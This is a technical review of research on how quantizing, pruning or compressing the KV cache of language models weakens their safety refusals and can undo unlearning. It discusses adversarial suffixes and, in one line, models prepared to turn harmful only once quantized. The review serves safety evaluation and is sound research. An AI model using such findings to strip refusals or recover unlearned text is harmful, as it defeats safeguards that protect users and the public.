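The results at temperature zero are more useful because greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but 5 to 12% of requests still received different labels across the five seeds. Qwen2.5-7B wrote identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, probably because the hardware's arithmetic varied slightly between runs. Such small differences can change a token choice only when the top candidates are nearly tied, and 4-bit rounding should disturb those choices much more. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical answers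 in at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 cases. Larsen recorded labels, not logits, so the near-ties are inferred, and they could have occurred well after the opening of an answer.

The unstable requests tended to be borderline. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the requests about copyrighted text fell below Larsen's stability threshold of 80% agreement, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Testing only blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss the refusals that compression is most likely to change.

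### The weight-delta argument

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAQ* that rounding pulls a fine-tuned model back towards the model it came from, whereas in the logit-gap account rounding errors have no particular direction. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounded weights must be whole numbers, rounding returns it to 5.0.

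Rounding up to 6 would keep the change but give a squared error of 0.49 instead of 0.09. A quantizer that minimises squared error will therefore choose 5. More generally, suppose a quantizer tries to minimise the error in the weight delta itself. The base weights cancel:

‖(W_quantized − W_base) − (W_tuned − W_base)‖² = ‖W_quantized − W_tuned‖².

This objective does not take the base model into account. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and the grid offers both 5.0 and 5.6. Rounding to either value gives the same error, although 5.0 erases the update and 5.6 doubles it.

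Yu and colleagues' method, Delta-Aware Quantization (DAQ), chooses the scale to preserve the direction of the delta. One version maximises the share of weights whose change from the base keeps its sign after rounding. Another maximises the cosine similarity between the deltas before and after rounding. In the example, a step of 1.15 would store 5.3 as 5.75, which is a larger error than before but keeps the weight above 5.0. DAQ needs both sets of weights but no calibration text.

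They tested it on DeepSeek-V3, which they had fine-tuned on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style. They then rounded the fine-tuned weights to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format whose grid points are further apart for larger numbers. On a style score from 0 to 2, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.215 before fine-tuning and 1.709 after it, at 16 bits. The table shows the scores after rounding, with a separate scaling factor for each block of weights or for each channel (a row or column of the weight matrix). The ranges cover three settings of the search.

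| How the scale was chosen | Style, block scales | Style, channel scales |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.081 | 1.323 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.260 to 0.516 | 0.440 to 0.642 |
| DAQ, sign of the delta | 1.571 to 1.718 | 1.505 to 1.761 |
| DAQ, cosine similarity | 1.554 to 1.647 | 1.545 to 1.726 |

The established methods SmoothQuant and AWQ scored 1.378 and 1.399. Scores for general ability stayed between 1.35 and 1.57 throughout, so the loss of style did not come from a general loss of ability. The error-minimising search did bring the weights closer to the fine-tuned ones, by 41% in the run that scored 0.260. The DAQ run that scored 1.718 increased the distance by 38%.

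These results give strong reason not to trust reconstruction error, but the delta measures don't fully explain them either. Cosine similarity was almost the same with standard block scales (0.239) as in the error-minimising run (0.235), while the style scores were 1.081 and 0.260. The test also covers only one model, one small dataset and one number format. It measured a style of conversation, so it doesn't show whether DAQ would preserve refusals.

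### Base weights on and off the grid

The example of 5.0 and 5.3 is a special case because the base weight lies exactly on a grid point. If training had instead raised the weight from 5.3 to 5.6, rounding would have given 6 and made the change larger.

Suppose the base weights are spread evenly between grid points one step apart, and training adds 0.3 of a step to each. For 30% of the weights, the update crosses the midpoint between two grid points, so the trained weight rounds to one step higher than the base weight does. The other 70% round to the same value as before training. Rounding therefore preserves the average update of 0.3 steps but adds noise to each weight's update, with a standard deviation of 0.46 steps.

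Real deltas can be much smaller than this. According to *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo each changed the weights by less than half a percent overall. If a 4-bit grid has a step of 0.1 and the weights are typically about 0.25 in size, a half-percent change is 0.00125, or just over 1% of a step. Roughly one weight in 80 would move by a whole step, and the rest would stay the same. For a single weight, the noise is about nine times the size of the delta.

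The delta can survive anyway because its effects add up across many weights while the noise partly cancels. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, estimate the ratio of signal to noise as roughly

√(n × delta / step),

where n is the number of weights that contribute about equally. With a million such weights and the figures above, the ratio is about 110. The estimate assumes independent errors, and a behaviour that depended on a few hundred weights would have much less protection.

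DeepSeek-V3 may be an unusual test case for this reason. Its developers released the weights in FP8, so the weights already lay on an FP8 grid when Yu and colleagues converted them to BF16 for fine-tuning. If the final rounding used nearly the same grid, it would have erased any update smaller than half a step, as in the example of 5.0 and 5.3. This suggests that Yu and colleagues' result exaggerates how far an ordinary model would revert, but that is an inference, since they did not test a base model whose weights lay off the grid.

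It would also help explain why minimising the error did so much harm. If training barely moved a weight, rounding it to the original grid gives an error no larger than its update. A search for the smallest error would therefore tend to recover that grid and restore the base weights. Block scales match the released format more closely than channel scales, and rounding with them did remove more of the style. But the error-minimising search also removed most of the style with channel scales, which should fit the old grid less well, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

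In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured what happens when base weights do lie on the grid. They fine-tuned Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 with LoRA, added the update to the base weights, and rounded the result to the format of the release. Rounding to BF16 left a change 34% the size of the original update. In Nvidia's release that mixes FP8 with a 4-bit format, the remaining change was 7% of the original size, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. A similar adapter trained in the standard way lost most of its benchmark gains after this rounding. Sandha and colleagues avoided that loss by rounding the weights at every training step, so that training favoured updates that still worked after rounding.

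Preserving the delta doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) describes models that had learned a preference for pandas. Two 4-bit quantizers preserved the delta equally well but changed the preference in opposite directions. In another test, the researchers rounded only the output layer, which fine-tuning had not changed, to 3 bits. The models' preference for pandas fell from 53–56% to 41–42%, while the base model's stayed at about 17%. Because that layer had no delta, the drop must have come from noise in how it converted the hidden state into token scores.

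### Telling reversion from noise

A quantized model may refuse less often because it has reverted to unsafe behaviour or simply because of noise. Wee and colleagues, who designed a contrastive quantization loss to prevent this drop in refusals, describe it as reversion. To tell whether a model has reverted, we need to see which tokens gain the probability that the refusal token loses.

Suppose rounding lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.90 to 0.70, and the base model's favourite opening is "Sure".

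| Opening | Before rounding | Reversion | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

With reversion, "Sure" gains 0.18 of the lost 0.20 probability, whereas with noise it gains nothing and the probability goes to openings the base model didn't especially favour. Real cases will fall between these two.

A higher probability for "Sure" does not by itself show reversion, because it would also rise if rounding lowered only the logit of "Sorry". Softmax would then raise every other token's probability by the same factor, and "Sure" would go from 0.05 to 0.15. The evidence for reversion is the additional increase of 0.08 above 0.15.

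The KL divergence from the base model can mislead here, because almost any damage that makes the aligned model less sure of "Sorry" reduces it. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" 5%, "Sure" 60% and everything else, treated as one entry, 35%. The aligned model's divergence from the base model is 2.38 before rounding. It falls to 1.51 with reversion and to 1.64 with noise. A better control would add random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the weights, and check whether quantization raises the probability of the base model's most likely token by more than the random errors do.

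By this standard, the DAQ experiment suggests reversion but doesn't prove it. Noise could also have disrupted a delicate style of speech, and the style score doesn't measure whether the model's other choices moved towards DeepSeek-V3's.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Better evidence of reversion comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. These averages cover methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities.

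One unlearning method reduced a model's score for reproducing BBC news articles from 58.4 to 0.3. The score was 0.1 after rounding to 8 bits but 33.2 after rounding to 4 bits. The original model scored 34.2 at 4 bits, so at that precision the unlearned model reproduced the articles nearly as well as the original did. Rounding lowered the score of a model trained without the articles from 20.8 to 18.5, so rounding doesn't raise the score by itself. Random noise could make a model say something other than "Sorry", but it is unlikely to make a model recite a particular article.

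Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery much as Yu and colleagues explain the loss of style. Unlearning uses small updates to protect the model's other abilities, so the original and unlearned weights often round to the same value. If the largest weight in a group is 200, their 4-bit grid has a step of 25 and their 8-bit grid has a step of about 1.6, so many more updates change the rounded weights at 8 bits.

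This explanation is incomplete for the same reason as the weight-delta argument, because small updates should survive on average when the weights fall evenly between grid points. Yuan and Yuan traced much of the recovery to the unlearning software, which stored the weights in BF16 during training and rounded them to the nearest value after every step. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by 0.4 to 0.8%, so most updates were too small to change the stored value, and 83% of the weights never moved. The updates that took effect were concentrated in weights close to zero, where the BF16 grid is finer. Some 4-bit formats have a wide gap around zero, so rounding to them undoes those updates.

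To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding during training. Stochastic rounding moves a value up or down at random, with probabilities that keep it correct on average, so small updates can accumulate. After ten passes through the data and conversion to a 4-bit floating-point format, the score for reproducing the articles was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding, but by then the stochastic version had unlearned too aggressively. At an earlier stopping point, which gave a fairer comparison, conversion to 4 bits raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with stochastic rounding.

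Stochastic rounding also made the updates larger, by 79% at the earlier stopping point, so their size may account for some of the difference. The choice of quantizer mattered too. GPTQ recovered a good deal of text when all the weights in a channel shared one scale, but very little in checks where each group of 128 weights had its own scale.

Whether safety training is equally fragile depends partly on how developers carried it out. In the OLMo figures, 39% of the weights did not change during the DPO stage and 52% did not change during reinforcement learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* attributes this to rounding. Rounding could have frozen those weights during training, as in the unlearning experiments, or the developers could have rounded only the finished weights to BF16. If the weights froze, the surviving changes might also lie near zero, where a 4-bit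 format could erase them. Nobody seems to have tested this for refusals.

### Signal degradation and computation collapse

In the cases described so far, the compressed model still works but makes some different choices. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this signal degradation in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, and distinguish it from computation collapse, in which parts of the network stop functioning. They used GPTQ to round the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models, then tested how well the models recalled simple facts, such as the capital of a country.

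At 4 bits, a correct answer that had ranked first typically dropped a few places but stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands, and the models produced common words such as "the" instead. The 4-bit error overlapped little with the main directions in the hidden state, with a similarity of about 0.3, so it behaved much like random noise. At 2 bits, the similarity was about 0.8, so the error disrupted the features that carried the information.

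The 4-bit model was also easier to repair than the 2-bit model. On facts that Llama 3.1 8B had known at 16 bits and lost at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored 67.9% of the answers. Amplifying the logits from the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75.2%. At 2 bits, none of the repairs that Zhou and colleagues tried without retraining worked. Rounding the first two layers to 2 bits and leaving the rest at full precision cut accuracy to 41.7% on facts that the 4-bit model still got right.

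The logit-gap account applies only to signal degradation. If refusals behave like facts, "Sorry" should still rank near the top in a 4-bit model that no longer refuses, and a modest correction might bring it back. In a collapsed model, words like "the" would outrank both "Sorry" and "Sure", so it would no longer make sense to ask which of the two gained probability. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the two conditions by the kind of damage, not strictly by the number of bits, so an engineer would have to check the ranks in each compressed model. They rounded only weights, so their results don't show where the boundary lies when activations are rounded too, as in W4A4.

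## What quantization and pruning do to refusals

In June 2026, two studies of quantized chat models reached almost opposite conclusions. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that most 4-bit models made with AWQ and GPTQ refused harmful requests much less often than the originals. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) concluded that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety.

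Earlier results were just as mixed. Hong and colleagues compared several kinds of compression in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). According to Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, they found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. *Compressed but Compromised?* similarly reports that quantization down to 4 bits made models harder to jailbreak, while heavier compression made them easier. On the other side, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, cite *Q-resafe* (2025) for consistent losses of safety across 66 quantized models. (Somebody can also prepare a model so that it behaves well at full precision and harmfully once quantized, but the results below are for ordinary models.)

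### Lost refusals and harmful answers

Kadadekar tested six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven of these were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions. The rest used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 2. Each combination answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety.

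In nine combinations, refusals fell by more than 10 percentage points while quality fell by less than 2. Quality here is measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
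| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ versions. Two more AWQ and GPTQ versions, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so only Qwen2.5 7B did well under both methods.

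The number of bits can't fully explain how much quantization changes refusal rates. In GGUF versions with 4 or more bits, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, according to the language model that Kadadekar used as a judge. The largest change in GGUF versions was 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. With AWQ and GPTQ, which both use 4 bits, the largest changes were 56.8 and 51.4 points. Part of the reason may be that the 4-bit GGUF format in this test keeps some weight matrices at higher precision.

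Some of the 12 to 16 points for Mistral's AWQ and GPTQ versions could also come from differences in software, such as how each program formats the prompt. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, from the same project, lists an 8-bit GGUF version instead of a 16-bit one as the baseline for the 7-billion-weight models, and the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in different software from that baseline.

The models that lost the most refusals are also the least convincing examples of quality holding steady. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve its quality by 8 points, and Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* attributes the gains of Llama 3.2 1B to degenerate output, with more repetition and a higher surface score. Phi-2 is an odd test case because Microsoft released it without alignment training. The best evidence that a 4-bit model can keep its quality and still lose refusals therefore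 comes from Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, where refusals fell by 12 to 23 points. Those losses are still large, and an engineer who checks only quality would miss them.

Prasad and Pal tested nine instruction-tuned models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 322,000 answers, roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature, and a panel of six language models judged them. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate the same or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

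The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kadadekar counted refusals and Prasad and Pal counted harmful answers. Gibberish is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so a small model that repeats itself instead of refusing would look very unsafe in Kadadekar's study but safe in Prasad and Pal's.

How safe a model is before rounding also matters. SmolLM3-3B already had the highest attack success rate of the nine models, so it probably made many of its refusals by thin margins, and rounding flips those most easily.

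Prasad and Pal found that temperature was a larger risk than quantization. At a temperature of 1, the most unstable model changed its decision on 53.0% of requests, even though average attack success changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1, so comparing single sampled answers will turn up many changes unrelated to quantization.

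### The best method depends on the model

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared four quantization methods on two models. They built the OpenSafetyMini test by filtering an older benchmark down to 1,067 English prompts that GPT-4o rated as likely to draw a refusal. Google's Gemma 2 27B graded the answers and agreed with human raters 92% of the time. The table gives the share of safe answers.

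| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. On Llama, 2-bit AQLM did better than 4-bit QuIP#. With about a thousand prompts, sampling error is around 1 point, so chance doesn't explain gaps of 5 to 8 points, though it could easily explain QUIK's 0.2-point gain over the original model.

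Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that QUIK protected Llama's refusals because it leaves the most important weights unrounded. But QUIK does the same for Mistral, so this is at best a partial explanation of why the two models differ. The unrounded weights may overlap with those Llama uses to refuse but not with those Mistral uses, though the study doesn't test this.

A result for one model and one method is therefore weak evidence about another pair. It may be even weaker evidence about W4A4, which also rounds activations, because most of these tests round only weights. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* examined seven ways of approximating a model's activations, including quantization, and found consistent losses of safety across ten aligned models.

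### Broken answers and the judges that score them

Some of the most alarming results come from models that can no longer write properly. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 450 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark to Qwen3-1.7B and used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. Qwen3-1.7B was judged to fulfill 56.7% of the requests at 16 bits, 59.8% at 8 bits, 60.2% with 4-bit AWQ and 77.6% with a simpler 4-bit method.

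Taken alone, the last figure looks like a collapse of safety. But Agnihotri and colleagues also measured repetition. For each answer they counted its runs of three consecutive words or tokens and calculated

R = (total runs − distinct runs) / total runs.

An answer counted as incoherent if R was above 30%. At 16 bits, 3.1% of answers were incoherent, compared with 42% under the simpler 4-bit method. When asked for the meanest possible insult, the model answered with a loop of sentences about not "insinuating" anyone.

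If 77.6% of answers counted as fulfilling the request and 42% were incoherent, at least 19.6% were both. Removing those leaves 58.0%, close to the 56.7% at 16 bits, so nearly all of the increase could come from incoherent answers that the judge scored as compliance. A repetitive answer can still contain something harmful, but I wouldn't use this result as evidence that rounding made the model willing to help. The same model's success rate on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, which suggests general damage.

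The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its results were much milder. It answered 14.7% of 300 SORRY-Bench requests at 16 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with the simpler method. The rise from 14.7% to 19.0% is 13 more answers, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so it could be chance. On a benchmark of requests to deceive people, the rate rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is about 2.7 standard errors and less likely to be chance.

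Human raters can separate broken answers from unsafe ones. Kharinaev and colleagues had five people with linguistics degrees label the answers of several Llama 3.1 8B versions as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or an error (gibberish or repeated text). The original model gave unsafe answers 7.4% of the time and errors 0.7% of the time. QUIK at 4 bits barely changed these figures, to 7.8% and 0.5%, but QuIP# at 2 bits raised them to 13.5% and 6.3%. About half of the drop in safe answers at 2 bits came from more unsafe answers, and most of the rest came from more errors.

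Phrase matching is worse at identifying refusals than a language model judge. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains something like "I cannot", and otherwise as compliance. For one 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar found that phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65.5 points apart. The refusal losses in the table of nine cases also seem to come from phrase matching, since the table includes a GPTQ version with a loss of 68.2 points, while the judge found no change above 51.4 points in any GPTQ version. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels and left all nine cases in the same category. The losses are therefore probably real, but their exact sizes depend on how refusals are counted.

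Multiple-choice tests can completely miss the loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal direction deliberately removed. It answered safely on 63.3% of OpenSafetyMini, compared with 93.1% for the original model. On the multiple-choice SafetyBench, both versions scored 73.9%, and the modified version did better on questions about illegal activities, scoring 70.5% versus 46.4%.

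### Refusal openings that drift

Kadadekar also examined how the remaining refusals began, which bears more directly on whether compression disturbs the opening tokens. Among the answers counted as refusals for each model and format, the study measured the share that used the most common opening, the number of distinct openings per refusal, how evenly the refusals were spread across openings, and average refusal length.

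Among the 45 compressed versions, those that lost more refusals also had more distinct openings per refusal (a correlation of 0.78), longer refusals (0.66) and a smaller share of refusals that began with the most common opening (0.56). In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, that share fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

We would expect this if rounding changed which opening the model chose when several were almost equally likely. A model that nearly always started with "I cannot" might now start with "I'm sorry", "As an" or a less common opening, and some of these new openings would lead to an answer instead of a refusal.

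However, the strongest of these correlations is partly a result of how the measure is calculated. Suppose a model writes 80 refusals with 4 different openings, which is 0.05 openings per refusal. If the quantized model writes only 20 refusals with the same 4 openings, the figure rises to 0.20, even though the openings haven't changed. The share of the most common opening doesn't have this problem, and its correlation is the weakest of the three. All the measures also exclude the openings we would most like to see, which are those of answers that no longer refuse.

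Kadadekar combined the four measurements into the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI):

RTSI = Σ wᵢ × φᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the size of the change in measurement i, rescaled so that the smallest change among the 45 versions is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight wᵢ is proportional to that measurement's correlation with the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43, which is high risk.

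With this cutoff, the index rated 23 of the 45 versions low risk. They included none of the nine cases in the table, nor a tenth, borderline case, the 2-bit version of Mistral 7B. This result is less impressive because the weights, the rescaling and the cutoff all came from the same 45 versions. Kadadekar also recalculated the weights 45 times, each time leaving out one version and then scoring it, and the index still rated none of the ten low risk. But when the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B was left out, its AWQ version, which had failed in much the same way, was still used to calculate the weights. Leaving out every version of a model at once would be a harder test.

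An engineer could do almost as well with a much simpler rule, which is to test every AWQ or GPTQ version and every GGUF version with 3 bits or fewer, and skip the rest. This rule also catches all ten cases, and it skips 22 versions, compared with 23 for the index. It requires no generated answers, while the index needs answers to harmful requests from both the original and the compressed model, and anyone who has those can count the refusals instead. I made up the rule after seeing the results, a flaw it shares with the index, so either may fail on other models.

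### Probes inside the model

If the change in openings causes the lost refusals, some sign of it should appear in the model before it writes anything. Kadadekar looked for such signs in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions and their 16-bit originals, and mostly found none.

One candidate was the entropy of the first token's distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(i) × log p(i).

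The change in entropy didn't separate the dangerous versions from the others (p = 0.61). But entropy is the wrong quantity for testing whether safety depends on the opening tokens, because it doesn't depend on which token is more likely. A model that starts with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. If rounding swaps the two probabilities, the entropy is still 0.33, even though most of the refusals are gone. A better test would track the logit gap between the most likely refusal opening and the most likely compliant one.

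The sample was also very small. Seven of the 11 quantized versions were dangerous cases, and two of the other four had lost safety along with quality. That left only two healthy versions for comparison, so even a good probe's results might not have been statistically significant.

Another candidate was the refusal direction, which researchers usually estimate by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Its cosine similarity to the original model's refusal direction was above 0.97 in every quantized version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) had reported a similar result for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After compression, removing a single direction from the hidden states still disabled refusals,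 and adding it still made the models refuse harmless requests.

A cosine of 0.97 is less reassuring than it looks. It corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so the new direction has a sideways part about a quarter as long as the whole. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, raises a more basic problem, which is that both directions are estimates from a limited number of prompts. Two estimates from different prompts will disagree somewhat even if the model hasn't changed at all, and their expected similarity is about

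1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind and d is the length of the hidden state. The separation ρ is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical spread within each group along one dimension. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, n = 256, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, which gives κ = 627 and an expected similarity of 0.994. We can learn little from a published similarity without comparing it with the expected one.

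Varshney applies the formula to a similarity of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili reported for a quantized model, and objects that they didn't say how many prompts it was based on. They describe using 128 prompts of each kind to find their directions. If the figure comes from those, the formula gives an expected similarity for Llama 2 of 0.967 or 0.987 if the direction didn't move, depending on how we apply the separation measured in the smaller Qwen model. Both are below 0.996, so there is no sign that the direction moved. But this doesn't prove that it didn't, because using the same prompts for both models gives the two estimates many of the same errors, which raises their similarity.

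Varshney's own test used simulated quantization of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 89 prompts of each kind. At 8 bits, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.9999. At 4 bits it was 0.965, while two estimates from different prompts within the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The direction had therefore turned slightly, but by more than sampling error would explain.

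Cosine similarity also ignores length. Suppose rounding leaves the refusal direction unchanged but halves how far a harmful request pushes the hidden state along it. The cosine is still 1, but the push towards "Sorry" is half as strong, so a refusal that was only slightly favoured could fail. In Varshney's 4-bit model, the average size of the hidden state along the direction was 93% of the original. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* reports that both refusals and activation along the refusal direction weakened under another kind of compression, which shortens the text a model receives and leaves its weights unchanged.

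A model can therefore lose many of its refusals even when the similarity is high. Kadadekar's results show that the orientation of that direction is a poor warning sign of this loss, but not that refusals fail for reasons unrelated to the direction.

Prosvirnin and colleagues examine the hidden state just before the model starts its answer. They estimate which vocabulary entries each layer is ready to express, and count those related to danger or refusal. They calculate how often a harmful request gets a higher count than a harmless one that merely sounds alarming. A result of 0.5 means the count separates the two no better than chance. They tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and report that quantization affected them in substantively different ways. The measure could help distinguish a model that no longer detects danger from one that detects it and answers anyway, which is hard to do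 from the text alone.

### Pruning

Hong and colleagues found that quantized models kept much more of their trustworthiness than pruned ones, and Chhabra and Khalili set out to explain why. They pruned half the weights of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using either magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, or Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its typical input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

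For each compressed model, researchers searched all layers and the last few positions of the prompt for the direction that best controlled refusal. In the quantized models, the best direction came from the same layer and position as in the original. In four of the five pruned models, it came from a different layer, position or both. For example, in Llama 2 after magnitude pruning, it moved from layer 14 to layer 12, and from the last position in the prompt to the fifth from last.

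They measured safety by phrase matching on 100 requests from AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates for the plain requests and for requests with an adversarial suffix, which is text chosen to get around refusals. "Refusals" and "Instructions" are the kinds of text they used to calibrate Wanda.

| Version | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, suffix | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
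| Original | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, instructions | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | – | – |

Wanda barely weakened refusals of plain requests. The damage appeared only under attack, so a test using only plain requests would have missed it. The calibration text also seems to matter. When it consisted of harmful requests and refusals instead of ordinary instructions, the attack suffixes worked about half as often on Llama 2 and about a third as often on Llama 3. These are differences of 9 to 11 answers out of 100, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the effect was in the same direction in both models.

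Chhabra and Khalili conclude that a change in the refusal direction goes with a loss of safety, but one of their own results fits this poorly. When they calibrated Wanda on instructions, the best direction in Llama 3 stayed at the same layer and position, yet the suffixes worked 13% of the time instead of 1%. The table also can't show that the quantized models were safer. It leaves them out because Chhabra and Khalili tested only models whose refusal direction had changed.

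Quantization may simply have been milder than pruning. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) compared the two at equal strength. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's hidden state into thousands of separate features, to measure how closely each feature's activity matched the original after compression. Rounding the weights of Google's Gemma 2 2B to 6 bits and pruning about 16% of them affected the model's text prediction similarly. The two methods also damaged largely the same features, and their damage scores had a correlation of 0.98 across the two models in the study.

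If this holds for refusals, pruning half the weights looks worse than ordinary quantization mainly because it removes so much. *Compressed but Compromised?* fits this view, since its models became harder to jailbreak after losing 10 to 30% of their weights. But *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* offers some evidence against it. It reports that in models that take images as well as text, pruning rotates and weakens internal features, while the features that survive quantization stay better aligned with the originals.

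### Rounding the key-value cache

A model can also lose refusals when engineers compress its key-value cache instead of its weights. When a model writes a token, each layer uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how much attention that token gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. In long conversations the cache can take up most of the memory, so engineers often round the numbers in it.

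Quantizing only the activations is a useful comparison for the weight-delta argument, because the weights stay at 16 bits and rounding can't move them back towards the base model's. If refusals still disappear, errors in the activations are enough to remove them.

Xu and colleagues rounded the caches of 11 aligned models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They used a classifier called WildGuard to measure the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. This share doesn't count answers that turned into refusals, so it can be above zero even if the model refuses as often as before.

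Models varied widely in how many refusals they lost. On AdvBench with a 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3%. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Size helped in some cases, and the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small was still safe at 4 bits. But the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost 98.4% at 2 bits.

Mistral 7B is the most worrying case, because its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. An engineer monitoring perplexity would have seen almost no change. The Qwen result is more dramatic but less surprising, because at 6 bits its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original and its score for following instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. This looks like computation collapse, and some of the "compliance" may have been gibberish.

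Results for Yi-1.5-9B with a 2-bit cache are also evidence against a simple return to the base model. The model complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. It had stopped distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones rather than becoming more willing to help.

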